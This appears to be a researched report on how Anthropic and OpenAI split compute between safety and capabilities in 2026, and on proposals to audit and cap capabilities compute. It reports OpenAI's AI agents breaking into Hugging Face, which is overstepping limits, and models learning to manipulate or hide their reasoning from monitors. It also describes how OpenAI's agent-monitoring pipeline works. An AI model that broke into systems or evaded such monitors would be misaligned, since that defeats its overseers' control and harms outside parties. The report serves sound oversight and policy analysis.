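Even if Anthropic's fleet had not grown since the end of 2025, 4% of it would be about 48,000 H100e. That is more than twice the 20,600 H100e that made up a fifth of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2023.

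### Counting half of the dual-purpose work

The press accounts give no amount for the work that Anthropic judged to advance safety and capability equally, so the amounts in the first column below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on the rule. The last column also assumes that research took 66% of all compute.

| Assumed dual-purpose work, as a share of research compute | Safety's share of research compute if half counts | Safety's share of all compute if half counts |
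|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 21% | 13.9% |

If dual-purpose work took 12% of research compute, counting half of it as safety work would double the reported safety share from 6% to 12%, with no change in how the compute was used. If it took 30%, Anthropic could report that more than a fifth of its research compute went to safety. A company that changed its counting rule between two reports could therefore appear to have greatly expanded its safety research.

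Some of this work could reasonably be counted. If a training method makes a model both more honest and more useful, leaving it out understates what the company does for safety. Excluding such methods could also give researchers a reason to prefer ones with no commercial value, because only those would clearly raise the published share.

On the other hand, splitting the compute in half is arbitrary. A company might run the same job, at the same size, for its commercial value alone. Its concern for safety would then have added no compute, so counting even half as safety work would be too much. Under Anthropic's rule, the company takes no credit for such jobs, but someone there still has to decide when the benefits are equal.

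Safety classifiers that screen customers' requests need a different correction because they run alongside customer inference, so their compute belongs in the company's total and not in research compute. Serving paying and free users took about 34% of all compute. If the classifiers used 5% of that, including them would raise safety's share of all compute by 1.7 percentage points, from 4.0% to 5.7%. Safety's share of research compute would stay at 6%.

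### One week, classified by Anthropic

The safety share in a single week can differ a lot from the share over the rest of the year, mainly because large training runs start and stop. Suppose one run used 40% of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July. If its chips sat idle after it ended, the same amount of safety work would be 10% of the research compute in use. If the chips went to other capability research, the share would stay at 6%. A round of safety tests before a release could also raise the share for a few weeks.

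Anthropic wrote the counting rule, chose which week to publish and classified its own work. Its strict rule for dual-purpose work is some evidence of good faith, since a looser one would have produced a higher figure. But staff may have misapplied the rule, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the classification.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total compute is easier to verify than the safety share. An inspector can compare a company's total with its chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity meter readings. To check the 6%, the inspector would also need job records and an understanding of what the researchers were trying to do.

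Even a fully audited share of compute would be an imperfect measure of safety effort. Business Today reported that Anthropic acknowledged some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. IT之家 reported that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team of 50 could use very few chips in months of studying how a model might evade its monitors, while one automated test repeated millions of times could use thousands.

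Outsiders therefore can't treat the 6% as the share of Anthropic's research effort that goes to safety, or use it to tell whether the safety researchers had enough compute. A better test would be how often the company refused their requests for more, the kind of evidence that exposed the shortage at OpenAI. Routine refusals would mean that compute was holding their work back. If the safety teams got everything they asked for and used 6%, giving them more chips would achieve little until they had more people or experiments ready.

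### Why Anthropic published the figures

Anthropic published its measurements five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. It wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", according to Wheatley, and to let society decide how to use the information. It also thought compute could become an important lever in a coordinated slowdown, and expected its own figures to change if one took place.

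EconoTimes mentions two ways Anthropic discussed of using that lever: reserving compute for safety work, and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The July figures suggest that these could conflict. Suppose AI-driven research used 25% of research compute, 12% of that went to safety, and the company cut AI-driven research by half. If the freed chips went to other research, where safety's share was 4%, the overall safety share would fall from 6% to 5%. To avoid this, a limit on agents would need to exempt safety research or be combined with a reserve for it.

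Soni reported that Anthropic would publish the new measures regularly. Several weeks of data would show whether 6% was typical, and a longer series whether safety research was keeping up with the company's growth. If Anthropic's compute spending keeps quadrupling each year, and prices and research's share of the spending don't change, safety compute would have to quadruple in a year to stay at 6% of research compute. If the amount of safety compute stayed the same, its share would fall to 1.5%.

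The reports would be much more useful if Anthropic gave accelerator-hours as well as percentages. Readers could then tell whether a higher percentage came from more safety research or from a pause in other work. Reporting whole quarters, or letting an outsider pick the sample weeks, would remove any suspicion that the company had chosen a favourable week.

Comparisons between companies would need a shared rule for counting dual-purpose work. Business Today reported that Anthropic wanted other laboratories to publish similar data but acknowledged that they had no standard method. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has since proposed a common system of audited disclosures.

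Anthropic appears not to have published a newer safety share by mid-November 2026, and EconoTimes was still using the July figures on 25 October. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could check the job records behind the 6% figure.

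On 5 November, the nonprofit research group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not how much of its research compute went to safety. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If Anthropic treats compute records the same way, the public may get an evaluator's verdict on the safety share without the numbers needed to check it.

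Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers move faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress at Anthropic and new safety measures. He didn't say whether the report would include a new figure for safety compute.

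## What OpenAI stopped and moved during its 2026 training pauses

Anthropic measured its safety share in an ordinary week, but OpenAI's work was disrupted for much of the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by barring its researchers from running some of their largest jobs. It later published figures on where part of the compute went. Within a week of one restriction, OpenAI had moved most of the affected chips to its other models, but the figures don't show how many went to safety research.

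### What stopped and when it restarted

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that gives models in training a place to run code, then restored it with new restrictions. A second round of restrictions began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. That level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

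OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, lists most of what stopped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with news of what had restarted:

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code, or using tools with internet access, in research clusters | Immediately after the July incident | One workload at a time, under new controls |
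| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | Smaller-scale work first, under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August | As each job moved to a more secure environment |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

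OpenAI called the largest run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether the run was using any chips when the hold began. If the run hadn't started, the hold didn't free any chips that were in use, but only let them stay on their existing work.

OpenAI didn't give the size of the delayed run. Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If the delayed run also needed 100,000 GPUs, each week of delay left 16.8 million accelerator-hours for other work, about six times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

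### Where Astra's GPUs went

OpenAI published no total for the accelerator-hours that sat idle or changed use, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives percentages for its reinforcement-learning workloads. In the week after 7 August, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out Astra's share. If *A* is the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and *B* is the allocation to all the others, then:

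- 0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.93 × *A*
- *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*) ≈ 25%

For every 1,000 GPUs in these workloads, the change looked like this:

| Models | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 255 | 104 |
| All others | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

The missing 23 GPUs may have been idle or used outside the group OpenAI analysed. Some of the 128 GPUs that other models gained could also have been new. If OpenAI's fleet was tripling each year, it was growing by about 2% a week, which would account for about 20 of the 128.

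The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the compute had moved rather than stopped, which fairly describes August but not July. After the 20 July shutdown, OpenAI's total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their jobs to work under the new restrictions. The 59.2% fall in August started from that reduced level.

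The difference is probably due to what each restriction covered. In July, OpenAI closed a service that many training jobs shared, so researchers could not simply switch to another model. In August, the tightest rules applied to Astra, and researchers could give its GPUs to models whose software already worked on the same machines. OpenAI didn't report what happened to the GPUs released in July. They could have gone to pre-training or customers, or sat idle.

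Safety research may have gained very little from the August shift. OpenAI didn't report how it split the extra 128 GPUs between safety and capability work, so safety could have received anywhere from none of them to all 128, which is 13% of the 977.

Some safety work also lost its GPUs. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning ran tests of safety and security improvements. A week after the restriction, Astra had only 41% of its earlier GPUs. If more than half of the earlier GPUs were still running these tests just before the restriction, at least 18% of the testing must have stopped or moved to another model, even if all the remaining GPUs ran safety tests.

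Capability research clearly continued. In August, the number of experiments per active researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the company's total compute had also grown. OpenAI expects any compute freed by new controls to go to other research. A rule that restricts one dangerous model can therefore work without slowing a company's research much or raising the share of its compute that goes to safety.

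### Work that had to wait for a secure environment

On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold because OpenAI's engineers had not yet moved them to environments that met the new security rules. These jobs could not run even if the company had plenty of GPUs for them.

Jobs that run model-written code must now use a stronger sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Network controls must also keep a compromised job from reaching the internet or OpenAI's other internal systems. To meet these requirements, engineers removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access rights, and began continuously testing the new boundaries by using models to attack them. They checked the jobs they had stopped in July one at a time, and some needed changes before they could resume.

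This kind of delay especially affects safety research on the newest models. Researchers have to run Astra with tools to find out whether it would try to escape a sandbox, and that is the activity OpenAI restricted most. They could have used freed GPUs to study an older model immediately, but the results might not have applied to Astra. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first.

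Suppose a company stops a training run on 50,000 chips, of which only 10,000 are in clusters that meet its security rules for the newest model. Its safety researchers can study that model on at most those 10,000. The other 40,000 can run older models immediately, so they will probably go to whichever teams have such jobs ready. An outsider who counted all 50,000 as available for safety research on the newest model would overestimate by at least a factor of five.

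Security work also took far longer than moving GPUs between models. On 1 September, six weeks after the first shutdown, some experimental runs were still waiting. OpenAI's weekly figures show GPUs moving between models within seven days, and the moves may have taken hours.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist predicted that AI progress would increasingly depend on confidence in monitoring (Pachocki, 2026), which would make permission to run a job a more common limit. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. More chips would let OpenAI check more of that reasoning but wouldn't make it a truthful record of what the model was doing.

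### The compute used for monitoring

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to superalignment in 2023.

Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators check the model's available reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

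Because the later stages do more work, the overhead depends partly on how often the detectors raise an alarm. OpenAI wrote that the overhead varied a lot between workloads. Nothing in the design fixes it at 20%, though Forkast called the 20% "a new, permanent cost layer".

The rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. From 7 August, they also covered every other internal use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI announced similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra-class models. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not bill customers for the extra compute.

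At this rate, with 20 units of compute spent on monitoring for every 100 spent on monitored inference, monitoring could take at most 16.7% (20 ÷ 120) of OpenAI's total compute, even if the company used its whole fleet for those two tasks. The true share is much lower because a lot of compute goes to work the system doesn't cover.

To estimate it, assume that research takes half of OpenAI's compute, as it did in 2025, and that 70% of the compute in monitored training goes to generating attempts. ROSE's measurements of agent training suggest a share of about that size. The remaining assumptions are guesses:

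| Assumed coverage | Monitored inference, share of all compute | Monitoring, share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of research compute is monitored training | 7% | 1.4% |
| 50% of research compute is monitored training | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| As above, plus a quarter of customer inference at the same overhead | 30% | 6% |

In the middle row, monitoring takes 7% of research compute. That is slightly more than the 6% Anthropic reported for all its safety research, a figure that excludes safety classifiers. If OpenAI also spent 6% on safety research and counted monitoring in the total, it could report 13%. The difference between the two companies' figures would then mostly reflect what each chose to count.

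Monitoring could reasonably be counted as safety compute. It uses chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for research or to serve paying customers, and it may stop an attack that alignment research could not have prevented that day. Excluding it would leave out a large amount of compute used to run models more safely.

But the compute used for monitoring rises and falls with the activity being monitored, so a pause could lower a safety share that includes monitoring. With safety research at 3% of all compute and monitoring at 3.5%, the combined share would be 6.5%. If OpenAI stopped all monitored training and moved the chips to work that needed no monitoring, the share would fall to 3%, even though the company had stopped its riskiest work.

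A company also can't move monitoring compute to alignment research unless it stops the monitored job or lets it run unmonitored. Reports should therefore list monitoring compute separately, next to the amount of activity it covers.

### The 5 to 10% attributed to Mark Chen

MIT Technology Review attributes another figure for the shift to Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI. He reportedly put the compute that moved from training new models to safety work at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 1 September and 6 September don't include this figure, so they don't show what total it is a percentage of.

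The phrase "training new models" identifies where the compute came from, but the percentage could be a share of any of several totals. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025. It assumes that research used half of the compute and that final training runs used a tenth of research compute, about the same share as in 2024.

| What the 5 to 10% could refer to | Share of all compute | H100e |
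|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 5–10% | 87,000–174,000 |
| Research compute | 2.5–5% | 44,000–87,000 |
| Final training runs | 0.25–0.5% | 4,400–8,700 |

The top row is 20 times the bottom one. The fleet had grown by August 2026, so all the H100e figures are probably too low. The bottom row seems least likely, because such a small transfer would hardly be worth announcing, but that is a guess about what Chen meant.

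Even if the denominator were known, Chen's figure would show how much safety's share of compute changed, not how large it was. A company that moved 5% of its research compute to safety could have gone from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 15%. "Safety work" might also include the new monitoring. In the middle case above, monitoring takes 7% of research compute, so it could account for the entire shift even if alignment researchers got no more GPUs. Adding Chen's figure to the monitoring estimate could therefore count the same chips twice.

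### The September pause and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI paused its most capable models again later in September for more safety and security work. Its GPU figures, published on 6 September, cover only the earlier restrictions. Researchers have fewer substitutes when a pause covers several models than when it covers only Astra, so a smaller share of the compute may have moved to other research in the later pause.

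Anthropic announced a different kind of slowdown on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, including limits on the speed of development, and described voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken, including delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage, where Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. He wrote that no security incident prompted the delay.

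Anthropic postponed a run that hadn't begun, though StanislavKrym's title uses the word "paused". The decision therefore didn't take any chips off pre-training, and the chips intended for the run were available for other work for six more weeks. If the run needed a fifth of Anthropic's compute, the low estimate for GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's fleet, six weeks of that capacity would cost about $900 million at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. Under its contracts, Anthropic would owe most of that even if the chips sat idle.

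*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presented the delay as new, but Anthropic had already told investors about it in its prospectus on 26 October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed this out and argued that nobody outside the company could verify either the original start date or the new one. It accepted that the schedule had probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay more credible, but it is not evidence of how Anthropic used the chips instead.

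Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. The rule gives safety researchers priority with the new model during that period, but doesn't require Anthropic to give them more chips. Capability researchers can keep using the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers turned to other models in August.

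### Moving staff without moving compute

Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted "resources" towards safety. "Resources" can mean engineers, chips or both. OpenAI's account shows that the new security rules required a lot of engineering work. Engineers who spend a month securing a cluster may use very little compute, and the cluster may go back to capability research when they finish.

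Anthropic's slowdown also involved staff. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, understood Amodei's essay to mean that a significant number of researchers were moving from capability work to safety and alignment. That doesn't establish that any compute moved with them.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers who use 6% of its research compute, and it transfers another 100 people to safety. If each newcomer gets as much compute as the existing safety researchers, the safety share rises to 12%. If the safety team's compute budget stays fixed, the share remains 6% and each researcher has half as much as before.

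Researchers who moved to safety teams would bring little compute with them through their AI agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent inference a day at customer prices. For 100 such researchers, that is about $60,000 a day, or 0.04% of the company's planned compute spending for 2026. Almost any large change in safety's share of compute would have to come from the GPU budget their new teams received for experiments that researchers and agents could run.

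## A proposal to publish, audit and cap compute used for capabilities

The figures OpenAI chose to publish about its 2026 pauses don't show how much compute safety research gained. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), standard reports that would show this for any large developer. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

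The reports are the first half of a plan to slow AI development. In the second half, companies would move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety, and the reports would prove that they had done so. In the same week, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "pacing" AI had become a popular idea although "no one knows what that means". Dean and Larsen define it in terms an auditor can measure, though they published quickly and said they were not very confident in any given detail.

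### From job records to a published allocation

A company would start with a database of every job on its chips, measured in accelerator-hours. For each job it would record the type of chip and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
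| Customer inference | Customer's account | Model, tokens, transcript where the company may keep one, and whether the output feeds training |
| Internal inference | Access key | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript where the company may keep one, and the work it monitors |

Anthropic's July figures left it unclear whether "research carried out by AI" included the experiments that agents started. Records of the links between jobs would fill this gap by letting an analyst add an agent's own inference to the compute its experiments used.

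The company would then convert its accelerator-hours into a common unit, such as H100e-hours. Dean and Larsen's sample database includes a research job of 96,000 hours on GB200s, or about 243,000 H100e-hours by peak eight-bit speed. They want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which can change safety's share of research compute. Suppose a company runs its safety research on H100s and its capabilities research on H200s, and safety takes 5.9% of research compute measured by speed. The two chips have the same eight-bit speed, but an H200 rents for about 23% more. If the company weighted chips by price instead, safety's share would fall to 4.8%.

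Next, AI models and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and the internal inference that supports such work.

Reviewers won't always be able to classify a job from the records alone. Another entry in the sample database is a 12,400-hour research job that runs a program named "evals.py" on a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The job could be testing whether a model is dangerous or helping to develop a more capable one, and a reviewer would have to find out which.

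The company would also estimate its idle compute, and electricity readings could help an auditor check this estimate.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks that covers the whole period, so a company couldn't choose a favourable week. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that aren't capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

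### The example before and after reallocation

Dean and Larsen illustrate the reports with an example company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Category | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | All research not in the next category | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effects on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
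| Serving customers | Inference for customers, through apps or other companies' software | 19% | 51% |
| Customer inference that feeds training | Customer use whose output helps train models | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Machines switched off or not in use | 7% | 7% |

A company might train on customers' conversations directly or paraphrase them first. The same accelerator-hour then serves a customer and produces training data, so Dean and Larsen count it in the capabilities total. That total falls from 66% to 20%. Without this small slice of customer inference, the columns add up to only 98% and 99%.

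Dean and Larsen divide internal inference between capabilities and safety according to its purpose, rather than giving it a separate row. Internal inference includes evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

The company moves 46% of its compute out of capabilities. Customer inference gets 32 of those 46 percentage points, and safeguard classifiers and non-capabilities research get 7 each. Most of the increase for classifiers only matches the growth in customer inference, since classifier compute rises from about 19 to about 21 units for every 100 units of customer inference.

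Dean and Larsen equate non-capabilities research with safety research. On that basis, the example gives four different safety shares:

| Safety share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Of research compute | 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% | 11 ÷ 30 = 36.7% |
| Of all compute | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 11 ÷ 100 = 11% |
| Of compute in use | 4 ÷ 93 = 4.3% | 11 ÷ 93 = 11.8% |
| Of all compute, counting safeguard classifiers as safety | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% | 22 ÷ 100 = 22% |

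The 5.9% is almost the same as the share Anthropic measured in July, although Anthropic's counting rule appears looser. After the reallocation, the company could truthfully report that safety took either 11% or 37% of its compute.

Safety research gets 2.75 times as much compute as before, but its share of research compute rises more than sixfold because research as a whole shrinks from 68% of all compute to 30%. If the company cut capabilities research by the same amount but gave safety research no additional compute, safety's share of research compute would still rise to 17%. Safety's share of all compute therefore better measures what safety researchers gain.

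Even that share depends on how the company classifies monitoring of its own AI agents. The safeguard classifiers in the example check for misuse, so monitoring the company's own agents for attempts to escape a sandbox doesn't clearly belong in the same category. In one of the scenarios for OpenAI, such monitoring used 3.5% of all compute. If the example company counted that much monitoring as non-capabilities research, only 0.5% of its compute would be left for the safety research most readers would have in mind.

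### What an auditor would have to check

An auditor would need to confirm that the machines it can see are doing the work the company claims, and that the company has no other machines. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that almost any plan to slow AI development depends on both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rules on compute that nobody monitors. Even a rule that only required safeguards would need both checks, since the company might switch the safeguards off on hidden machines.

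Job records help with the first check. The second requires a full inventory of the company's chips, which for Anthropic alone would involve at least five suppliers.

The 30 project descriptions give outsiders a small check of their own. Suppose a company wrongly labels some capabilities work as non-capabilities research. The chance that at least one such project appears in a sample of 30 depends on how much compute it uses:

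| Mislabelled share of non-capabilities compute | One report | Six reports, about a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 97% |
| 5% | 79% | more than 99% |
| 10% | 96% | more than 99% |

These figures assume that the company draws each sample honestly. A reader would also have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description, so the real chance of detection is lower.

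Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from executives. A company could also satisfy the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose, for instance by getting capabilities work done on machines that aren't counted.

To discourage this, Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under SB 53, a California law, then move to financial disclosures or new regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards facing such penalties to check the figures much more carefully themselves.

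Dean and Larsen believe extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, an auditor could still confirm that the example company's capabilities compute had fallen from 66% to 20%. But the auditor couldn't tell whether safety research had doubled from 4% to 8%, because the error would be larger than the entire share that went to safety research before the reallocation.

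The 6% is also a forecast for a system that nobody has built. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement weren't ready to use. Auditors inside a cooperating company have an easier job than inspectors in a rival country because they can read internal records and interview staff, and they would have to rely heavily on that access at first.

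### The 15% cap and a year's delay

Dean and Larsen propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control from people, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable, such as an international treaty.

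The cap is stricter than their example. A company at 20% would have to move another 5% of its compute out of capabilities.

A cap of this size might delay a company's capabilities work by about a year. Lowering the capabilities share from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. But the cap is a percentage, so the amount it allows grows with the company's fleet. If the fleet triples every year, capabilities compute returns to its old level after about 16 months. If the fleet quadruples every year, that takes about 13 months. The company's capabilities compute therefore runs 13 to 16 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

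Progress itself might fall behind by more or less than that. Researchers can find better methods with less compute, and some safety research also makes models more capable. The estimate of a year also assumes that companies comply. If hidden or mislabelled work took another 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% would really be using 21%. If its fleet tripled every year, its capabilities compute would be about 12 months behind instead of 16.

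A capped company could still train very large models. Fifteen percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 261,000 H100e, roughly four times the number of chips in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. The cap limits research as a whole, and the company would choose between one large run and many experiments.

Lifland considers this an advantage over delaying only large runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while a run waits, the company builds up progress that it can use all at once when the run begins. Competitors could also steal the improvements. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run has these weaknesses to the extent that the company continued its experiments.

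The 15% cap stays the same all year, however dangerous current models are. IFP's risk thresholds would preserve the benefits of AI progress while the danger is low, but regulators would have to set the thresholds correctly and notice in time when a company crossed one.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on American companies' compute would probably reduce the United States' lead over China without ending it. The article put that lead at six to seven months, which is shorter than a year's delay, but it argues that Chinese developers would slow down too because they learn so much from American models and methods. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. They are also short of chips. If Chinese developers depend less on American progress than the article assumes, the cap would reduce the lead by more.

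### Minimum shares and published research

The cap works only if auditors can tell capabilities work from safety work, and no definition separates them cleanly. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capabilities gains through work outside the capabilities category.

The line between safety and capabilities research would still matter a great deal to safety researchers. Under a 15% cap, projects that improved both would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same compute. If they needed 5% of the company's compute, they would use a third of the allowance. The cap would therefore give companies another reason to prefer safety research with no commercial value.

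*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an earlier proposal, begins with a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development. This would avoid some of the sorting, because an auditor would only have to separate research from customer service. But the cap would also limit safety research unless regulators exempted it, and an exemption would bring the sorting problem back.

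Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had earlier suggested another way around the problem. Regulators would require each company to use a minimum share of its compute, whose size he left open, either to provide inference to outside safety organisations or to do internal safety research and publish all of it. The company would gain little advantage from using that compute for capabilities, because an outside organisation's work is less likely to suit the company's own systems and more likely to leak, and competitors could copy anything the company published.

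Hubinger accepted that companies could game the rule by choosing poor outside partners or publishing bad safety research, but argued that it would still help by making capabilities research more expensive and alignment research cheaper. He also thought it would be easy to enforce, since many employees know how their company uses its compute and could report a violation. As a second choice, he suggested requiring a share of compute for customer or other external inference of any kind. That would be simpler to check but do less for alignment.

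In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed specific percentages for a similar rule. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25% for safety research that they publish. They could then use at most 5% for capabilities.

These minimums don't fit the categories in the November example. The example company has 7% of its compute idle, so it couldn't use 95% of its total for the two required purposes. Regulators would have to apply the minimums to compute in use and decide which category safeguard classifiers belong in. Even with idle compute left out, customers would have only about 56% of the example company's compute after the reallocation, and safety research about 12%.

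To estimate the effect of the minimums, the AI Futures Project assumed that they would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities directly, so each unit of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities a fifth as much as a unit spent on them directly. The effective capabilities share would then be 10%, twice the official share. The spillover assumption is a guess, and the true amount would depend on what companies chose to study.

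A safety team may need to work with its company's real training code to learn how the newest models behave, and the company won't want competitors to see that code. If regulators required full publication, teams might study older or simplified systems instead, and the results might be less useful. The August proposal would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Auditors would still make sure that companies published any advance in capabilities.

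The authors were unsure how well this would work, so they suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% for safety. Little would be lost if companies used all of that 5% for capabilities instead. Anthropic already uses about 4% of its compute for safety research, on the central estimate, so a 5% minimum would mainly change how much of its research it had to publish. The full 25% would require about six times its current share.

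The August post also proposed limiting which models companies may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule is a deployment lag, and Anthropic's 14-day restriction on using new models for capabilities research is a very short one. By late November, Hubinger preferred blocking companies' internal use of new models over moving compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged a compute cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, but thought a combination would be best. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would have more effect later, when new models would speed up research the most.

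### Trade secrets and private conversations

Job records would give auditors access to some of a company's most valuable information, including its code and training datasets. The published percentages could also be useful to competitors, who might guess that a large training run had started if capabilities compute rose sharply from one fortnight to the next. Longer reporting periods would hide such events better, but a company could then break the cap for longer before anyone noticed.

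Auditors could see the full records while the public saw only totals. This would protect secrets, but the public would have to trust the auditor, as it had to when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research.

Some customers pay for "zero data retention", which means the company doesn't keep their conversations. Dean and Larsen's database would record how many tokens such a customer used and on which model, but no transcript. An auditor could therefore measure the compute but not tell what the customer used it for. If a quarter of customer inference in the example were under zero data retention, it would make up 13% of all compute after the reallocation, more than the company uses for safety research.

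A company could benefit from research that an outside customer did on its models, so the August proposal would have companies agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems and not to train on their customers' data. Auditors could check the promise not to buy such data partly through purchase records, without reading private conversations.

An agreement among competitors also carries legal risks. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat agreements to slow AI development as illegal deals to restrict output or innovation. US exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. A company that published its own allocation would face less of this risk than companies that agreed on a 15% cap. A cap set by law would remove the need for a private agreement.

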